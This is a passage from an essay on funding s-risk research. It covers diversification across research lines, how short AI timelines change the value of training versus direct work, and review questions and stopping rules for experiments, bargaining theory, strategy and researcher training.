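Diminishing returns are the usual reason to support several kinds of work. Suppose the first four researchers to experiment on models add 10, 6, 3 and 1 units of value, while the first four in bargaining theory add 8, 5, 2 and 1. Four researchers would produce 20 units if they all ran experiments, and 29 if two ran experiments and two worked on bargaining theory.

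Funders may also learn by starting small in several areas and expanding the one that does best. The Center on Long-Term Risk has been trying a version of this since June 2026, with research affiliates who can develop new agendas outside its main interests, including ambitious ideas that need time. Starting small only helps if some results arrive before the next funding decision. Work on institutions might take 20 years to show an effect, so funders would learn little about its value from a two-year trial.

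Disagreement about values is another reason to divide research effort. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying governments against space exploration to prevent suffering, while another lobbies for it to build a great civilisation across the galaxy. If their efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted their money. They might do better to support exploration together, with safeguards against suffering. A shared fund could likewise pay for some alignment work and some s-risk work, so that donors with different values all gain something.

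The same conclusion doesn't follow for someone giving £10,000 alone. The gift is too small to use up the best opportunity, so splitting it usually just moves money to worse ones. Splitting money can also leave every project too small to work. If two laboratories each need £200,000 to run an experiment, giving each £100,000 may mean that neither learns anything.

Diversifying across projects offers less protection if they would all fail for the same reason. For example, experiments on spite and theories of surrogate goals both depend on developers adopting the results. Someone worried that developers won't listen could add work that doesn't depend on them, such as training government advisers. A project that probably does harm isn't worth including just because it differs from the others.

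### How short timelines change the balance

The sooner decisive AI systems arrive, the less time there is to benefit from preparation. Suppose a researcher can do 1 unit of useful work a year, or spend two years training two others who are equally good. After T years, direct work produces T units. Training produces nothing for two years, and then the three researchers together produce 3 units a year, for a total of 3(T − 2). The two totals are equal after three years. After ten, training has produced 24 units and direct work only 10. If just one of the trainees stays in the field, training catches up after four years.

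Most people are unsure how long they have. If there is a 30% chance that the decisive period ends in two years and a 70% chance that it ends in ten, direct work yields 7.6 units on average and training yields 16.8. A substantial chance of a short timeline is therefore not enough to rule out training. Direct work does better only if each unit is worth at least 16 times as much on the short timeline as on the long one. That could happen if a single finding might change how a developer trains the decisive system, but it is a strong assumption.

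Short timelines especially weaken the case for working on institutional reform and moral attitudes, which usually take decades to change. They strengthen the case for experiments on current models in one respect, because dangerous systems are then more likely to resemble those models. In bargaining theory, they make it riskier to leave questions to AI research assistants, which may not become good at conceptual work in time.

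A deadline reduces the value of waiting, but it isn't evidence that an intervention helps. Funders in a hurry should therefore lower their standards for polish and certainty before they lower their standards for avoiding harm. For example, they could accept a rough experiment on three models instead of a careful one on twelve, but still refuse to publish a method for making models sadistic.

### Review questions and stopping rules

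Funders can agree with researchers in advance on what would end or shrink a project. DiGiovanni gives the example of a checklist the charity hopes to write of simple mistakes that could prevent AI systems from using SPIs later. The charity might drop it if most of the danger turns out to come from something a checklist can't fix, such as a race to make commitments first.

A stopping rule shouldn't end work too early. A good line of research with a 20% chance of producing an important result each year has a 51% chance of producing none in three years, so three years without one is weak evidence that the work is bad. It is better to ask whether researchers are passing the intermediate checks that success would require. The periods in the table are suggestions, and funders should shorten them if they expect decisive AI systems soon.

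| Line of work | Review question | Expand if | Stop or cut back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | Do the tests predict what models do in new settings? | An outside team confirms a prediction that the researchers wrote down beforehand | After two years, no measure of spite or sadism predicts behaviour outside its own test |
| Bargaining theory | Could agents that developers are likely to build meet the assumptions? | A proof drops a demanding assumption, or a test shows that surrogate goals deflect threats | For three years, each dropped assumption makes way for an equally demanding one, or AI assistants can do the work as well |
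| Strategy research | Has it changed a decision? | It leads someone to delay, redesign or cancel a project for reasons that an outside reviewer accepts | After 18 months, it has produced no conditions for acting and changed no plans |
| Training researchers | What do former trainees do that narrowly rejected applicants don't? | More of them do useful work on s-risks three years later | The two groups do equally well, or trainees mostly move to work that increases the danger |
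| Broad measures | Has the project improved its proxy, and does the proxy still seem to track s-risks? | The proxy improves more than in a comparable group without the project | Other funders would pay anyway, or there is a credible way for the improvement to increase s-risks |

Someone other than the researchers should judge the answers, because the researchers' jobs may depend on them. If part of the work is private, the funder could pay a reviewer to read it in confidence. Evidence of harm should count for more than evidence of slow progress, because a harmful project can make an s-risk more likely, while a slow one wastes money. A credible new way for a project to backfire is therefore reason enough to pause it while researchers investigate.

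If a line of research fails its review, its money should go to the next best use, which may be outside the field. For example, if experiments keep failing to predict behaviour, the funder could move the experiments' budget to bargaining theory, provided that theorists can use the money and are passing their own checks. If every line fails, the funder should stop paying for s-risk research and keep at most a small reserve to pay someone to watch for conditions that would justify restarting it.
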